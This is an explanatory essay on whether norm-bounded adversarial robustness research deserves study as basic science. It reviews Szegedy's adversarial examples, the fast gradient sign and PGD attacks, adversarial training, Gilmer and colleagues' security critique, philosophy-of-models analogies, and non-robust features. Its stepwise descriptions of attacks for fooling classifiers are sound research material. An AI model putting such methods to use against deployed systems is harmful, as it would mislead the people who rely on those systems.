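# Is norm-bounded adversarial robustness worth studying as basic science?

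## What is norm-bounded robustness, and why did it draw a security objection?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on inputs designed to make it fail, which are called adversarial examples. In the best-known examples, a researcher takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then mislabels it, often with high confidence.

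Most research on adversarial robustness assumes that an attacker can move an input only a small, fixed distance, measured by an Lp norm. A model has norm-bounded robustness if its answer stays correct at every point within that distance. Security researchers object that no real attacker is limited in this way. Defenders of the research often reply that it was never about attackers. They say the limit sets a clean, tractable problem, and working on it teaches something about how neural networks generalize and what they represent. The strength of this reply depends largely on the details of the problem and of the critics' objections.

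### A puzzle about neural networks

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list. In the usual notation, set out in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a colour picture of h by w pixels is a vector x, a list of 3hw numbers giving the red, green and blue of each pixel on a scale from 0 (fully dark) to 1 (fully bright). The network computes a score for each label, and its answer f(x) is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss L, which is large when the correct label y gets a low score. The network's clean accuracy is the share of pictures kept out of training that it labels correctly.

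Goodfellow (2018) recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the write-up of a keynote lecture, that clean accuracy on several benchmarks was near human level by about 2013. Before that, mistakes were so common that nobody had reason to be curious about strange ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined how a good network classifies images very close to one it gets right. The common assumption was that the label would stay the same, since a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a truck into an ostrich.

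They tested this by taking a picture x and a wrong label l and looking for the smallest change r, in straight-line distance, for which f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid picture. An exact solution is hard to get, so they approximated one with a standard numerical optimizer. This worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one display, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two of the 255 steps a pixel value can take.

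Random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Designed changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on a separate half of the data. This is surprising because it rules out the simple explanation that the errors come from each network's own accidental quirks. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" whose structure depends on the data in a way that is not obvious.

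All of this was a finding about learning, and nobody had attached a security problem to it yet. (Goodfellow, who was a co-author and says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with concurrent work on gradient-based attacks, published earlier in 2013.)

### Measuring a small change

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can compute with it. For an original x and an altered version x′, the differences v = x′ − x have a p-norm

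$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and each choice of p gives a different notion of size. Carlini and Wagner describe the three in wide use. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest change to any single pixel value. L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all, a count that has its name by courtesy, since the formula breaks down at p = 0.

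The three distances can give very different measures of the same change. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number in one of these pictures by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 8/255 (about 0.031), an L0 distance of all 1,024 pixels, and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing only one pixel, from black to white, gives an L∞ distance of 1 (the largest possible), an L0 distance of 1, and an L2 distance of about 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size in L2, although the first is faint and covers the whole picture and the second is a single conspicuous dot.

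The norm ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this setting lets every value change by up to 8, independently of the others. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 may range only from 0 to 11 because values cannot be negative. Each of the 3,072 values in an image therefore has up to 17 options, and the number of different images in the ball can have nearly 3,800 digits.

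A classifier has norm-bounded robustness at a correctly labelled example if it gives the right answer on all of them. To turn this into a score for the whole classifier, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

It takes the highest loss in the norm ball around each example x with true label y, then averages that worst loss over examples drawn from the data. Papers more often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the ball. Since nobody can check every image in the ball, this figure is an upper limit on the classifier's true accuracy under attack. A better attack can lower it, and only a mathematical proof can show that no better attack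 exists.

### A toy problem with free labels

The field uses the L∞ ball largely because of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a change η to the input moves the output by w·η, where w is the vector of weights. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the most damaging change moves every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This moves the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so for a fixed ε the damage grows with the size of the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture and ε = 8/255, the output moves as far as it would if about 96 inputs of average weight changed from dark to bright. In a linear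 model they trained to tell 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justified the L∞ limit by the precision of the data. An image format with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not answer differently when every change is smaller than that. The paper's MNIST experiments used a much larger limit, a quarter of the full range, on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits.

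The ball also makes test points easier to label. Testing a classifier on a point outside any data set requires knowing its correct label, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If ε is small enough that the true class cannot change, each point in the ball can take the label of the example at its centre. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in retrospect that the Lp version was meant as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy", in the hope that whatever solved it would solve other problems too.

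On this view, the perturbations need not be imperceptible, as Goodfellow explains in his lecture. He would like to test classifiers on every possible input, and since he can't, he wants the largest ε that preserves the label. This is also why he prefers L∞ to L2. Excluding 1s, the closest pair of different digits he shows for L2 is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 but leaves it clearly a 4. An L2 ball large enough to include that noise therefore also includes pictures of other digits, whose free labels would be wrong. In L∞, the noisy 4 is 0.3 away and the nearest different digit is 0.76 away.

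### How attacks and adversarial training work

An attacker who wants the worst point in the ball can use the same calculus that trains the network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, and that entry tells how fast the loss would rise or fall if the value went up a little. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one full-sized step in the direction of those signs:

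$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a linear model this is exactly the worst point. For a deep network the slope at x is only a local guide, and one long stride can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore made projected gradient descent, a many-step version, the standard attack:

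1. Start at a random point inside the norm ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has strayed further than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

This attack is not guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the peaks were far apart but nearly all the same height. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better. Gilmer and colleagues add that computing norm-bounded robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

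The defense uses the attack as an ingredient. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe the procedure as a loop. The trainer draws a batch of training images, runs the attack on each against the current network, and updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but on the attacked images with their original labels. Each new batch must be attacked again because the network has changed. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals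 the gradient of the plain loss at the worst point, so the update follows the correct gradient. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

The strength of the inner attack matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on one-step attacks, which cut its error rate against them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, such networks overfit to the one-step attack and have no robustness against the many-step one. They trained their own CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack with a step size of 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, the strongest attack they tried. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared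 with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Critics came to use this loss of about eight points on ordinary pictures as one of their main pieces of evidence.

### The security objection

By 2018 the toy problem had grown into a literature on defense. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that used what they call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may add a change of Lp norm up to ε, and wins if the classifier errs. Many of these papers began by presenting small perturbations as a serious danger to deployed systems, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which systems were in danger and from which attackers.

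Security researchers look for an answer in the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers mainly by what they can change, and looked for a real product or service that each kind might attack.

| What the attacker may submit | Cases that Gilmer and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
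| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | Slipping commands to a voice assistant inside an innocent-sounding recording; walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

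The standard rules come closest to the top row, which is empty. In the other rows, an undetectable change would often help the attacker, who could deny more or go on for longer before being caught. But an attacker who can't manage one just makes a bigger change or starts from a different input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping, or with a film of a television screen, because they want the pirate to succeed. A spammer builds the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

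Even if an attacker did need to stay undetected, an Lp limit would be a poor way to describe that constraint. Hardly anyone notices when a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes pixel values sharply along every edge, so the distance is large in any Lp norm. Rotation has the same effect, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. Conversely, images that are close in Lp distance can look different to people. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif and colleagues (2018) showed altered CIFAR-10 and MNIST images to 299 people online, who frequently took two images within the customary Lp limits for different objects or digits. That finding is a difficulty for the toy problem as well as the security argument, because the free labels depend on the class staying the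 same inside the ball. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a later behavioural experiment that compared several distance measures with people's judgments of when a change first becomes noticeable. None matched those judgments, though the rarely used pixel 3-norm came closest.

The most common example in the defense papers is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so carmakers already have to build cars that cope with missing ones. A sign detector that gives up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist invisible changes is not obviously an improvement.

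They make similar objections to the other stock examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines gains little from a subtly altered licence plate, since a misread plate goes to a human reviewer. Sprays that overexpose the photograph stop the human from reading the plate too. A bank teller who looks at the image will catch a forged cheque that only a neural network misreads. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and have no reason to stay close to a randomly chosen earlier program.

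An empty row in a 2018 table is limited evidence, since Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and allow that a realistic case for the standard rules might still turn up. Their stronger point is that the burden is on anyone who claims to improve security to name one system that the work would protect. They knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system.

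Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, conceded most of this the next year. They called the Lp threat model highly limited but defended it on security grounds, because a classifier that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who can do more. This is right as far as it goes, since an attacker with more options can always use the small change. A secure classifier would therefore need norm-bounded robustness, but the argument leaves open whether that robustness is worth having if it causes more errors on ordinary inputs while the easier attacks still work. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) raises the same objection to research that proves robustness mathematically, and warns that such research may even harm security. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of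 deep learning, accepts the milder half of the objection, describing the norm ball as a threat model and denying that it is a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

### The test set attack, and a disagreement among the critics

Gilmer and colleagues also made an argument that holds even if one accepts the standard rules. An attacker who is given random pictures can submit them unchanged, one after another, until the classifier gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack. It works on any classifier with less than perfect clean accuracy, and a defense that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier. In the CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues, the ordinarily trained network misclassifies 4.8% of unmodified pictures, so the attacker needs about 21 tries on average. Adversarial training raises the error rate to 12.7%, which reduces the average to about 8 tries.

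People do attack classifiers this way, at least for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users who had beaten "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users fooled it with objects including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. None of them needed access to the network or any knowledge of how it worked. From cases like this, Gilmer and colleagues drew the general rule that a defense that raises the error rate on ordinary test data should be assumed to make the system less secure unless someone shows otherwise.

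Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper records his dissent in a subsection under his name. He argues that an academic benchmark's test set need not resemble what a system will meet in use, and that the share of all possible inputs a classifier gets wrong matters little in most cases. For security, he thinks it matters whether the errors are easy to find, whether different models share them, and whether they repeat reliably. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single point for any given picture. The set of all such points has no volume, yet an attacker can go straight to the point for a given picture and will almost always find an error there.

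He would decide how to trade off clean accuracy against robust accuracy by estimating how often attacks occur, because it is too optimistic to assume there are no attackers and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. In his example from ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, a defense called adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended network only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers who stay within the norm ball. The same calculation gives about 15% for the CIFAR-10 networks above, even if the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image, which is the assumption most favorable to the defense.

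Goodfellow is surely right that a count of errors is a bad measure of security by itself. But this may not answer the test set attack, which is also easy to carry out and repeat, since anyone who finds one picture that the model gets wrong can send it again and again. His own lecture lists this repetition as one of two ways in which real attackers depart from the assumptions of ordinary machine learning. He and his co-authors still differ over how much weight the attack deserves, and the answer will depend on whether the target is, for example, a phone app that allows unlimited tries or a website that bans users after the first offence. They agreed that the norm ball does not describe real attackers, and one slide in the lecture has the heading "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

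Gilmer and colleagues did not ask researchers to stop studying small perturbations. They exempted work with motives other than security from their criticism, and they asked researchers proposing defenses to either consider a broader, more realistic attacker or give a more specific reason, probably unrelated to security, for using the standard rules. Goodfellow added a footnote suggesting one such reason, that studying small-norm perturbations can be useful basic research.

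## What does it mean to defend the work as basic science?

In a footnote to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow calls research on small-norm perturbations "a useful form of basic research" when it illuminates fundamental techniques, shortcomings or advances in deep networks, and adds that it may later matter for security too. The condition is important because it excludes a paper that raises robust accuracy by two points but explains nothing.

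The critics, Gilmer and colleagues, similarly end their paper by suggesting that the field could present defenses against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning and drop the claim to security. They write that an error an attacker finds by solving an optimization problem is still an error, and worth removing if possible. Both sides therefore accepted some form of the basic-science argument as early as 2018. But the literature contains at least six different versions of that argument, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

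### Reasons that need no attacker

Some researchers value adversarial examples because they expose a puzzle about generalization, which is how a model trained on some examples handles new ones. Goodfellow closes his lecture by arguing that networks get the right answer for the wrong reason, like Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but took the answers from the questioner's body language. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, shows a photograph of a cat that a network labels guacamole. He calls this "not a real threat" but thinks it points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models. That is a good reason to find out why these errors happen, but a much weaker reason to spend years raising robust accuracy, unless the defenses help to explain the errors.

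Others defend the norm ball as a method. Part of their case is Goodfellow's point about automatic labels, and the rest is that a precise rule lets people prove each other wrong. Carlini and colleagues argue that even research with no security motive needs a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. If someone announces a "robust" classifier and states no limit, a critic can defeat it by swapping the picture for a different one, or the inventor can dismiss every successful attack as unfair. If the claim is instead robustness to changes of L2 norm up to 1.5, a successful attack of L2 norm 1.4 refutes it. An attack that stays within 0.1 in L∞ but exceeds 1.5 in L2 may be useful research, but it does not refute that claim.

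This view has gained support as researchers turned to chatbots, where attacks have no exact definition. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recognizes two valid reasons for research on attacks, studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and argues that every paper should state which one it serves. For understanding, it recommends formal, well-defined sub-problems, with Lp perturbations as the example to follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that an attacker without limits can typically get past any defense, so researchers learn little from testing against one. It also argues that robustness research mainly seeks long-term insight rather than immediate protection.

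A blog post on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues gives a less familiar reason to accept the norm ball. The obvious replacement is a rule allowing any change that preserves the picture's content. Writing that rule requires specifying which pictures people see as having the same content, which may be no easier than working out how people recognize things at all. The "correct" test could then be as hard to build as the correct classifier. This seems right, and it helps explain why researchers kept a rule they knew was crude. The norm ball offers automatic labels and a clear score, but so does any formal game, including chess. These virtues make it convenient to study but don't show that it is worth studying.

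Carlini and colleagues list three common motives for work on defenses, and only one of them, stopping real attackers, is about security. Another is to test how badly a system could fail by chance. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, and it would take about three billion to have a 95% chance. An attacker searches for the failure directly, so if a powerful attacker finds nothing, that is strong evidence that random events won't cause a failure either.

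A failed search for adversarial examples limits the errors that random perturbations could cause, but a successful search is weak evidence about them, since an attack that follows gradients can reach points that random noise would practically never hit. The noise experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed how large that difference is. Even a failed search covers only the region searched, and the L∞ ball includes faint noise from a camera sensor but not rain, a tilted camera or an odd viewing angle. Carlini and colleagues allow for this in their checklist, where they ask researchers with this motive to use a threat model that captures the relevant perturbations.

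Carlini and colleagues' remaining motive is to measure progress towards human-level ability. On several tasks, machines match or beat people on ordinary inputs, yet an attacker can often reduce the machine's accuracy to random guessing, far below that of the least informed person. They take this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and so treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. But the human side of the comparison is uncertain. They note that people seem to fall for some adversarial examples when they have little time to look. And since nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, nobody knows how people would do against attacks designed for them as carefully as these are designed for networks.

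### Olsson's proof of concept

The fifth claim comes with a distinction that is useful for the whole debate, between unsolved research problems and real-world threat models. The AI researcher Catherine Olsson drew it in 2019. A threat model has to describe a plausible attacker, while a research problem only has to be something nobody yet knows how to solve. In a note announcing her post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Olsson wrote that machine-learning experts usually know the difference, but people in media and policy often miss it.

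*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) argues that adversarial examples deserve study and serious concern, but that most of the reasons people give are "overly literal". The post instead treats them as a proof of concept. If a system's safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes, adversarial examples show that the system is unsafe, whether or not anybody ever exploits the mistakes.

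This is logically the strongest of the six claims, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. Small perturbations make especially good counterexamples because they leave the correct label beyond dispute. People could argue about whether a dachshund in a hot-dog costume is a fair test, but not about the label of a truck that looks the same as before. But the argument was complete once Szegedy and colleagues had published their first pictures. It gives designers a reason to stop relying on perfect classifiers, but it doesn't justify another thousand papers on defenses. Some designers never relied on perfection, such as the carmakers who already have to plan for missing stop signs.

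### Is norm-bounded robustness necessary for security?

The remaining claim is that norm-bounded robustness is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness to stronger attackers. Carlini and colleagues make this claim, and Rando and colleagues repeat it. It is the only one of the six that appeals to realistic attackers, so it is the most exposed to the security objection.

Let B(x) be the norm ball around a correctly labelled input x, and let A(x) be the set of inputs that a realistic attacker could submit in its place. A secure classifier answers correctly everywhere in A(x). The claim follows if

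$$B(x) \subseteq A(x)$$

because a classifier that is right on all of A(x) is then also right on all of B(x). Put the other way, any error in the ball is an error the attacker can use. But if some of the ball lies outside A(x), the classifier might make all its errors there, where the attacker cannot go.

The condition holds for someone who uploads image files to a website and controls every pixel. It is doubtful for malware, because a detector often works from a list of features extracted from a program, and a small change to that list may not correspond to any program that runs. It fails for someone who tampers with a road sign, who can put paint on the sign but cannot brighten a chosen pixel of the sky. Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that researchers usually assume, often without saying so, that attackers control the input features directly. They also hedge the claim with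 "almost certainly", so it is a generalization that allows exceptions.

Even if an attacker can reach every point in the ball, robust accuracy may not measure security. It usually counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, but a malware author gains only when the classifier labels a malicious program harmless, and a thief only when a phone misidentifies him as its owner. A classifier could make errors throughout the ball that help neither of them. The attacker also has to find the error. Researchers normally assume that he has full knowledge of the network, but a social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload. This obstacle is weaker when adversarial examples fool several networks at once, because an attacker can prepare them on his own network. Finally, the true class must stay the same throughout the ball. If ε is too large, a classifier can pass the test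 only through excessive invariance, which means keeping its answer when the content has changed. Norm-bounded robustness is then a defect.

Even if all of these conditions hold and norm-bounded robustness is necessary for security, it can still be a bad target, because improving it can weaken other things that security requires. A secure classifier must also classify ordinary pictures correctly and resist cropping, rotation and whatever else attackers try. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gained norm-bounded robustness but made more errors on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, without certainty about what attackers can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

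Defenders of the claim rarely discuss a further problem. Resisting any weaker attacker is necessary for resisting a stronger one, so researchers can't use necessity alone to choose which weaker attacker to work on. Gilmer and colleagues use the same form of argument to recommend resistance to random changes that preserve a picture's content. This is also necessary for resisting a skilled attacker who can choose among the same changes, and it is easier to measure, because the tester only has to sample the changes and count the errors. Someone who prefers the norm ball has to rely on one of the other five claims.

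### Toy models and model organisms

On one of his slides, Goodfellow calls the norm ball "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists have bred for over a century. He says the norm-ball game is interesting for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant for most practical purposes. Philosophers of science have studied when simple models and laboratory animals can teach people about other things, so the comparison lets us use their work to judge the argument.

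*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes a toy model as an extremely simple and highly idealized model meant to give individual scientists understanding. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez) counts Thomas Schelling's model of segregation among the classic cases. In Schelling's model, two kinds of people on a grid move house if too few of their neighbors are like them. Real cities are nothing like this grid, but the model shows how mild preferences can produce sharp segregation. *It's not a game* (Nguyen, 2019) goes further and argues that such models, which give up precision for generality, can be accurate without resembling their targets if people interpret them properly. On this view, the fact that real attackers aren't confined to the norm ball does not discredit it as a model.

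Flies are a different sort of model. Ankeny and Leonelli (2010) describe model organisms as a special group that biologists have standardized for comparative research. Their definition, which the podcast Big Biology quotes in *Life in the lab*, includes the "hope" that the results will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones. CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is an obvious counterpart to the standard laboratory strain, because it lets hundreds of groups compare results.

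Levy and Currie, in *Model organisms are not theoretical models*, argue that model organisms and theoretical models support conclusions in different ways. Someone who uses a theoretical model relies on explicit, known analogies between the model and its target. A biologist who studies flies to learn about people extrapolates empirically, often on the basis of shared ancestry. The norm-ball problem mixes the two. The rule about what the attacker may do is an idealization, like Schelling's grid. The networks are real, and they share something like ancestry with the networks in products, since people build both with similar designs, data and training methods. That is some reason to expect lessons about networks to carry over to products, but it is no reason to expect lessons about attackers to do so.

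*Exemplary and Surrogate Models* distinguishes two ways biologists use model organisms. They use zebrafish as an example of vertebrates in general, and rodents as stand-ins for one particular species, humans. The two roles call for different standards when choosing a model and drawing conclusions from it. Gilmer and colleagues showed that the norm ball is a poor stand-in for attacks on real systems, but it could still be a good example of how neural networks go wrong.

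### Four tests

There is no agreed checklist for choosing a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), philosophers are still examining which criteria justify the choice. But someone who defends the norm ball as basic science should be able to show at least some of the following.

| Test | Evidence for the norm ball | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
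| The problem is tractable | Researchers can agree on when a defense has failed, and scores rise because someone understood something | New attacks keep overturning old results, or scores rise only with more data and computing power |
| The real case shares its mechanism | One property of networks causes errors both in the ball and in ordinary use, and changing that property changes both | Errors in the ball have a cause of their own, such as a quirk of one data set or training recipe |
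| Its results hold elsewhere | Explanations or defenses also work for other norms, rotations, bad weather, sound or text | They work only for the norm and the ε that the researchers chose |
| It yields findings that other work would have missed or reached later | A surprising finding depended on worst-case search or adversarial training, and people outside the field use it | Other researchers reached the same finding without these tools, or would have reached it as soon by studying realistic problems |

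The six claims do not all depend on the same tests. Olsson's proof of concept depends on none of them. The case for clear scores depends mostly on tractability, and the puzzle about generalization depends mostly on the mechanism. A result meant to bound what chance could do has to hold for the kinds of chance events that a system will meet.

The norm ball makes it easy to state what a solution would be, but that doesn't make the problem tractable. Goodfellow listed the problem's difficulty among its attractions, which is fair up to a point, since a problem that is solved immediately teaches little. But a toy problem is supposed to be easier than the real one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, rates the tractability of adversarial robustness as low to medium, because a lot of attention has produced only modest progress.

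Biologists face a well-known difficulty in showing that a mechanism found in animals also operates in people. *Models and mechanisms*, an article on animal research, explains that they must know something about the process in people to show that an animal is a suitable model, but if they already knew how it worked in people, they would not need the animal. The article proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the steps of the process in the animal and then check the target at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, suggests that many problems in research on language models are of the same kind. People who study image classifiers have an advantage over biologists because they can experiment on the target directly. They can take a property that seems to cause errors in the norm ball, remove it from a network,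 and see how the network's errors on ordinary pictures change. A correlation between the two kinds of error would be much weaker evidence, since better networks may simply do better at everything.

Goodfellow applied the third test to the norm ball himself. He had hoped for a simple solution that would also work outside the ball, but by 2018 he called the outcome disappointing. The best results came from training directly on the score, and the resulting defenses did not generalize outside the ball. This counts heavily against the defenses but less heavily against the basic-science argument. An explanation of adversarial examples could carry over even when the defenses do not, just as biologists may learn how a disease works from a drug that cures mice but fails in people. Schwinn and colleagues, who favor simplified problems, concede that in practice progress on a proxy can create a false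 sense of security.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can rerun the history of the field without the norm ball. One candidate already available in 2018 was virtual adversarial training, which uses small worst-case perturbations to learn from unlabelled examples. Goodfellow reports that it beat the other methods in an exhaustive benchmark of learning from mostly unlabelled data. That is a real contribution outside security, but a better training technique does not yet explain why networks fail. Carlini (2021) wrote in the slides for a talk that he did not care whether a defense is robust, and cared that "we learn something new". But he was urging researchers to move on from the norm ball to content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. He argued that attackers there have little access to the classifier, don't know how it processes its inputs, and in the case of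 malware have no use for Lp perturbations. He expected such differences to lead to new ideas. If he was right, defending the norm ball requires showing that it is a better source of discoveries than those problems, not only that it has produced some.

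## What did the non-robust features experiments find?

The strongest candidate for such a discovery comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the label even on new pictures, but that people cannot see and a small perturbation can reverse. Until then, most researchers had thought adversarial examples were aberrations that arose because inputs have so many dimensions or because a network had fitted accidents of its training sample. On that view, better training should eventually remove them.

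### A toy distribution

Four of the six researchers had already worked out the idea in a toy problem. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, start with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and d weak features, which are random numbers that lean very slightly towards the label:

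$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Suppose p is 0.95, there are 10,000 weak features, and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the features are independent, so their errors mostly cancel when averaged. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations toward zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right about 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

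Now an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06 (an L∞ ball). This is tiny compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. But the attacker moves all 10,000 weak features in the same direction, so their average moves by the full 0.06, from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.13%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the attacker can only shrink it to 0.94 in size and cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95% accuracy.

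Small changes add up here as they did in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear models. What is new is that the classifier has no defect to repair, because it needs the weak features to do better than 95%. Using all the features in the best possible way gives an accuracy of about 99.95%, which the same attack cuts to about 0.6%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. When ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

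$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% under attack.

The reason is that the shift gives the weak features of a +1 example exactly the distribution that −1 examples normally have. If the strong feature of the shifted example is correct, nothing distinguishes it from an ordinary −1 example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. An accurate classifier has to answer −1 on those ordinary examples, so it must also answer −1 on the shifted one. The factor of 19 appears because the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. (Whether real pictures force the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness is a separate question.)

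### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned this picture into definitions. A feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so that different features are comparable. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

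$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make:

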